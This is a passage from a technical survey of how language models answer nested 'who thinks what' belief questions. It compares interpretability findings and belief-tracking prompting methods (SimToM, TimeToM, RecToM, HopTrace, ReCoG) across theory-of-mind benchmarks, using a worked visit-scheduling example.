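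Other kinds of nesting provide broader support. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found a shared store and a new selector for past beliefs, for a painting of a photograph, and for a painting within a belief. The last result held in three model families. But none of these cases has two believers. The method also can't show whether a new selector is made of separate parts, so we don't know whether a selector for "Anna thinks Ben thinks" combines one for Anna with one for Ben.

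### Which passage an answer depends on

You and colleagues also looked inside the two open models they tested on HopToM, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Most of the models' second-order errors were inner-belief answers. The researchers blocked attention to individual paragraphs to see which ones the answers depended on.

They measured the effect in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. A drop of one nat divides an answer's probability by about 2.7, a drop of 12 by about 160,000, and a drop of 17 by about 24 million. The table gives the average drop across questions of different nesting depths.

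| Answer | Hidden text | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Paragraph that settles the full belief chain | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | One paragraph that settles a shorter chain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | All paragraphs that settle shorter chains | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Correct | The same number of random paragraphs | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Wrong, but right for a shorter chain | Paragraph that settles that shorter chain | 12.6 | 11.2 |
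| Wrong, but right for a shorter chain | Paragraph that settles the full chain | 0.01 | 0.13 |

In the visit example, the first result means that a correct "Saturday" would depend heavily on Linda's first announcement. But that announcement also contains the answer, so hiding it would affect both a model that followed the chain and one that picked the earliest date. The experiment therefore can't show which of these the model did.

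The small effect of the other paragraphs also doesn't show that a model skipped a step. The "Sunday" announcement determines only what David himself thinks, and without it he would still think that Kailey thinks Saturday. The answer should depend on evidence that he missed her later conversation with Linda. Yet for a typical answer, only about one paragraph had an effect of more than one nat. When that evidence was in a different paragraph, the model may not have used it, or may have already carried the information into a later part of the text.

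The wrong answers in the table are ones that follow a shorter chain of beliefs than the question asks about, such as the second-order answer "Sunday", which ignores Kailey. Across all depths, Gemma made 214 of these errors and Qwen3 made 187, and the paragraph for the shorter chain had the largest effect in 81% and 90% of them, respectively. These errors become common in deeper questions, making up 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's on certified fourth-order questions.

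Inner-belief answers like "Monday" leave David out instead. The two kinds of error can coincide when both people hold the same belief. But You and colleagues did not analyse inner-belief answers separately, so their intervention doesn't explain them, though they are the most common second-order error.

They also patched activations in pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name. Whichever of the three names changed, information about it moved directly to the last token at similar layers. It did not generally pass through the other names, as it might have if the model combined them one at a time. Changing the outer believer could alter the answer, so the models did not always ignore that person. You and colleagues caution that the models may still form intermediate nested beliefs that this method did not detect.

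The models relied less on the paragraph that settled the full chain when they were given answer options. With options, hiding that paragraph lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 9.0 nats for Gemma and 4.0 for Qwen3, compared with 16.9 and 12.5 when they answered in their own words. On fifth-order questions, the drop for Qwen3 was only about one nat. This fits the idea that models sometimes eliminate wrong options instead of finding the answer in the story.

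Gemma and Qwen3 answered with extended reasoning turned off. A model that reasons in writing can note what David knows and then refer back to that note, so its answer may depend on different text. These experiments don't show what happens with extended reasoning, in closed models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, or in long natural conversations.

Researchers could test the role of the outer believer more directly by extending Prakash and colleagues' visibility experiment. In one version of the visit story, David has gone home when Linda tells Kailey about Monday. In the other, he secretly listens at the door. Kailey thinks "Monday" in both, but the correct answer for what David thinks she thinks changes from "Saturday" to "Monday". If copying the activations for the sentence about David's whereabouts produced the same change, the model would be using what David knows. A model that ignored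 David would answer "Monday" both times, and one that ignored Kailey would switch from "Sunday" to "Monday".

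## Methods that track each speaker's view, and what their gains show

Several methods use an extra prompt or an ordinary program to handle one step of answering a nested question separately. That step might be working out who heard what, or picking the event that determines the answer. If the score rises, the model was probably having trouble with that step. But the gain could also come from the extra text and chances to reason that most of these methods give the model.

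### Filtering the text for one person

*Think Twice* introduces SimToM, a method that uses two prompts. The first asks the model to list only the events a named person knows about. The second replaces the story with this list, tells the model it is that person, and asks the question.

On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 67% when it answered directly and 81% with SimToM. It scored only 59% when a single prompt asked it to both filter the story and answer. When human annotators did the filtering, the score rose to 96%. The model could usually answer once people had worked out what the character knew, so its main weakness was filtering.

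For second-order questions in ToMi, SimToM filters the story only for the outer believer. In the visit example, David's version contains "Saturday", Kailey's departure and "Sunday". It omits "Monday", so the model can't easily give the inner-belief answer. But the model must still notice that Kailey left before "Sunday"; otherwise it will answer "Sunday". Filtering for Kailey instead would keep "Monday" and remove what David heard without her. With either filter, the model still has to work out one of the two layers itself.

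The results fit this explanation. SimToM raised GPT-4's score on first-order ToMi questions from 51% to 94%, but on second-order questions only from 66% to 76%.

### A timeline for each person

*TimeToM* describes a method that also handles second-order beliefs. It assigns a numbered time to every sentence or remark, then has the model list the times of those each person is aware of. For a nested question, it finds the times that appear on the lists of everyone in the belief chain. It then asks the model a first-order question about the inner believer, using only the text from those times.

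David's list contains "Saturday" and "Sunday", and Kailey's contains "Saturday" and "Monday". They share only "Saturday", which is the right answer.

With this method, GPT-4 answered 94.5% of ToMi's second-order questions correctly. In a separate comparison on higher-order ToMi questions, it scored 79% with the outer believer's timeline alone and 96% with the shared events. GPT-3.5 improved only from 65% to 69%, and *TimeToM* attributes the smaller gain to mistakes in the lists. GPT-4's main remaining difficulty was evidently picking the relevant events, at least in stories where each person usually knows what the other has seen.

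However, the shared times are the same for "David thinks Kailey thinks" and "Kailey thinks David thinks". In the version where Kailey secretly listens at the door, "Sunday" would be on both lists, so the method would suggest "Sunday" instead of the correct answer, "Saturday".

### One view inside another

RecToM, which Lei and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids this problem by building the inner believer's view from the outer believer's view instead of from the full transcript. It works in four steps:

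1. The model turns each event or remark into short facts, and a program keeps a record of what is true after each one.
2. The model decides which parts of the record the outer believer could observe. Where that person observed nothing, their earlier belief carries forward.
3. The model repeats the second step for the inner believer, but starts from the outer believer's version of events.
4. The model answers a plain factual question, such as "When is the visit?", from the final version.

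The table applies these steps to the visit example.

| What happens | Full record | David's view | Kailey's view within David's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda tells both "Saturday" | Saturday | Saturday | Saturday |
| Kailey leaves, and Linda tells David "Sunday" | Sunday | Sunday | Saturday, carried forward |
| David leaves, and Linda tells Kailey "Monday" | Monday | Sunday, carried forward | Saturday, carried forward |

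The method removes "Monday" in the second step, before it considers Kailey. If she had secretly heard "Sunday" by listening at the door, the answer would still be "Saturday", because David's version would not include her listening. Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting beliefs satisfy KD45, but the proof does not guarantee that the model has correctly judged who observed what.

On FANToM's two-option questions, RecToM had the highest overall score with all four models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

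| Model | First-order, chain-of-thought | First-order, RecToM | Second-order, chain-of-thought | Second-order, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.0 | 96.1 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.5 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.5 | 87.3 | 75.5 | 84.6 |

The method helped more on first-order questions than on second-order ones for every model except GPT-5.4. With the method, Gemini answered only two more of the 143 second-order questions correctly, and Qwen only one more. We would expect this if FANToM's second-order questions rarely require a model to consider what the outer believer knows, although these two models also had less room to improve on them.

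A model can still answer wrongly when the record of a speaker's view is correct. In one FANToM conversation, Victor leaves and comes back, and the question is who he believes joined later. The correct answer is Victor himself. RecToM's record included his return, but the model did not connect "joined later" with "returned".

Lei and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. When the models updated the facts themselves instead of leaving this to a program, scores fell by at most 1.5 points. Without the written facts, the models had to infer the current situation from a list of past events, and scores fell by 2 to 5 points on FANToM and 4 to 11 on Hi-ToM.

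### Recording first and looking up later

You et al. divide the work differently in their own method, HopTrace. A model reads the text once and records each piece of news, who received it, and who knew that they did. It can also record that one person secretly watched another receive the news, or that people wrongly think someone received it. A fixed program then uses these records to answer any number of questions.

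The visit example needs three records, one for each of Linda's announcements. To find what David thinks, the program searches back from the end for the latest record that changed his belief, which is "Sunday". To find what David thinks Kailey thinks, it searches from the end again for the latest news that David believes Kailey received. It skips "Monday" because David doesn't know about it, skips "Sunday" because Kailey wasn't there, and stops at "Saturday".

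You and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and measured the average loss over 900 questions, including controls.

| Change | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| List the people involved without recording who knew about whom | 23.5 |
| Step back through each person's own beliefs instead of searching separately for each layer | 39.9 |
| Have the model apply the lookup rules instead of the program | 20.4 |

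A variant of the visit example shows how the second change can cause errors. Suppose Linda privately tells Kailey "Monday" before she privately tells David "Sunday". A method that steps back would start from David's latest news, "Sunday", then look for the last thing Kailey had heard before that. It would find "Monday", the inner-belief answer, although David still thinks that Kailey thinks "Saturday". The error occurs because the method checks only when Kailey heard the news, not whether David knows she heard it.

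The third average combines very different results. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well when they applied the rules themselves, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%. So some models can follow the lookup rules when they have good records, even if they don't when answering directly.

On 90 questions, You and colleagues replaced the models' records with correct ones, and accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%, so all the errors on these questions came from the records. The perfect score was partly to be expected, because the researchers designed the questions and the program around the same rules. It shows that the lookup works when the records are right, but not that the rules would suit every conversation.

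Poor records also explain much of the difference between the two open models. HopTrace raised Gemma 4 31B from 33.2% to 67.7% on the whole test, but Qwen3-32B only from 25.3% to 38.7%. Qwen3's records often left out who had observed whom, or who seemed to have received the news but hadn't. On certified questions that no simple answer solves, both models scored about 10% when answering directly, while with HopTrace Gemma scored 58% and Qwen3 31%. The simple answers include the inner-belief answer, so this is good evidence that explicit records help models with questions they can't answer by ignoring someone. However, these scores combine questions with two to five believers.

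### Little difference at second order

The next table compares the methods on HopToM's certified questions about prose stories. Each percentage is an average over four models, which were not asked to use extended reasoning.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
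| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

At second order, only 5.5 points separate the best method from the worst, and HopTrace is half a point behind TimeToM. But HopTrace beats the next best method by 22 points on fourth-order questions and 38.5 on fifth-order ones. Looking up five layers is no harder for the program than looking up two, provided the right record exists. The deepest questions also depend on some of the earliest events in the story, which may be easier to record because the characters' views have not yet diverged much.

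The second-order averages hide larger differences between models:

| Model | Chain-of-thought | TimeToM | RecToM | HopTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 58 | 83 | 74 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63 | 64 | 61 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 | 48 | 49 | 69 |

TimeToM raised GPT-6 Sol's score by 25 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 20. Each score comes from 100 questions based on only ten situations, so smaller differences may not mean much. TimeToM and RecToM also lowered the average first-order score by 16 to 18 points compared with chain-of-thought. Extra steps give a model more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake about who heard something can make the later steps wrong too.

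Even HopTrace got a third of the second-order questions wrong. If those errors had the same cause as the errors that correct records eliminated, the models often recorded what a person learned but not who else knew about it. You et al. don't report how many of the remaining errors were inner-belief answers.

HopTrace also used far fewer tokens, about 4,200 to answer all nine questions about a story, compared with about 86,000 for TimeToM and about 165,000 for RecToM to answer five.

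### Two sets of scores on Hi-ToM

Lei et al. report that RecToM scores 100% on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, 99.5% with Gemma 4 and 98.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. You et al. later ran RecToM on the same test and got scores between 61.3% and 79.8%.

Different models can't be the whole explanation, because both groups used Gemini 3 Flash. The table compares their results for that model.

| Method | Lei and colleagues | You and colleagues |
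|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 92.3 | 70.6 |
| TimeToM | 87.8 | 45.6 |
| RecToM | 98.5 | 67.5 |

All three methods scored much lower in the second study, so the conflict is not mainly about RecToM. Three other differences could have contributed.

The first is the answer key of *HI-TOM*, which sometimes gives different answers for the two copies of a question. If You and colleagues scored both copies, a method that gave the same answer to both could get at most 88.5%. HopTrace's best score, 87.6%, would then be close to the maximum. But You and colleagues don't specify which copies they scored, and this limit would explain at most 11.5 points of the 31-point difference for RecToM.

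Lei and colleagues selected 400 tasks, 80 at each order, and don't explain how. Only 65 fourth-order questions have the same answer in both copies, so their 80 fourth-order tasks must include either some questions with conflicting answers or both copies of some questions. A perfect score on this selection doesn't mean a perfect score on the full test.

The second difference is how much the models reasoned. Lei and colleagues used Gemini's default setting, high reasoning effort, while You and colleagues did not request extended thinking. Not requesting it may have lowered the chain-of-thought score. It is less likely to explain RecToM's score, because Lei and colleagues still got 97.3% with Gemini on low effort, although low effort is not the same as none.

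The prompts are a likely cause of much of the remaining difference. Lei et al. wrote theirs around Hi-ToM's own rules, for example that everyone notices when a character enters or leaves a room, and a small change in these rules could alter many answers. You et al. adapted the methods' prompts but don't print the adapted versions.

RecToM's 100% score came on selected questions with prompts designed for the test, so the method may not work as well when someone else sets it up. In the second study, it averaged 72.0% on Hi-ToM, slightly below chain-of-thought's 73.3%.

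Tracking prompts also did little for smaller models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three open models on Hi-ToM with SimToM and other structured prompts. The best prompt for each model added only 2 to 6 points, leaving all three below 50%. Answered example questions from the same group of stories helped more, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 41.4% to 60.3%. The examples may have taught the model the test's conventions or given clues to the answers, so the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning about beliefs.

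### Predicting beliefs in telephone calls

ReCoG, the system that Soubki and colleagues built for Common-ToM, must work without a script that lists who is in the room. For each call, a small language model trained on the other three predicts what each speaker believes about a proposition. Fixed rules turn those beliefs into common-ground labels, and further rules produce the yes-or-no answers.

ReCoG scored 70.4% on first-order questions, 71.3% on second-order and 71.2% on third-order. GPT-4 scored between 62% and 66%, and a much larger model trained on the questions themselves scored between 63% and 65%. Predicting the speakers' beliefs explicitly therefore worked better than answering the questions directly.

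ReCoG's equal scores across the three orders are less impressive than they look, because it answers questions with the same rules that produced the answer key. If it predicts the labels correctly, it gets the answers right at every order, so its errors come from the predicted labels, not from combining layers of belief.

ReCoG's rules also give both speakers the same common-ground label, so it can't represent a case where A thinks they agree on something but B has rejected it. This hardly affects its score, because the two speakers' common-ground labels differ in only 54 of the 7,374 questions. The limitation would be serious in a conversation with a real misunderstanding.

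### What rules about hearing leave out

RecToM's prompts for Hi-ToM include rules that work well for the test's simple stories:

- A person in the room observes what happens there.
- Only the speaker and listener know about a private remark.
- Everyone knows about a public claim.
- Everyone knows when someone enters or leaves a room.

Each rule can fail in ordinary conversation. Kailey may be in the room but reading her phone. David may see Linda whisper to her and guess the subject without hearing a word. He may also have gone home and not know Kailey has come back, although under the last rule he would know. In the visit example, the rule's mistake is harmless because he still doesn't hear "Monday". But if he knew Kailey was alone with Linda, he might reasonably suspect that she had heard something new.

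The rules for updating beliefs are just as important. In the visit example, everyone believes Linda, so hearing a date is enough to change a belief. Real listeners may doubt a speaker, misunderstand a remark or believe only part of it. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that RecToM depends on tests that specify what people can observe and how events change their beliefs. You and colleagues also leave uncertainty and degrees of trust for future work.

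A model could try to infer what the text doesn't state, but this can introduce new errors. *Think Twice* includes an informal test of SimToM on 30 questions about everyday situations. In one, a writer wonders why someone hasn't replied to a message. GPT-3.5 usefully guessed that the person might be busy with schoolwork, because the text had mentioned studying. In another, it invented a detailed perspective with no basis in the text.

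Knowing exactly who heard what would not be enough for the two parked vans either. The giver and the follower both hear "the parked van", so filtering by what each heard leaves them with the same words. To answer which van the giver thinks the follower has in mind, a record must also include what each person took the words to mean. HopTrace's format allows for misperceptions, and its program could look up the answer once they were recorded. But the model writing the record would first have to detect that the two people were thinking of different vans, which they had not yet noticed themselves.
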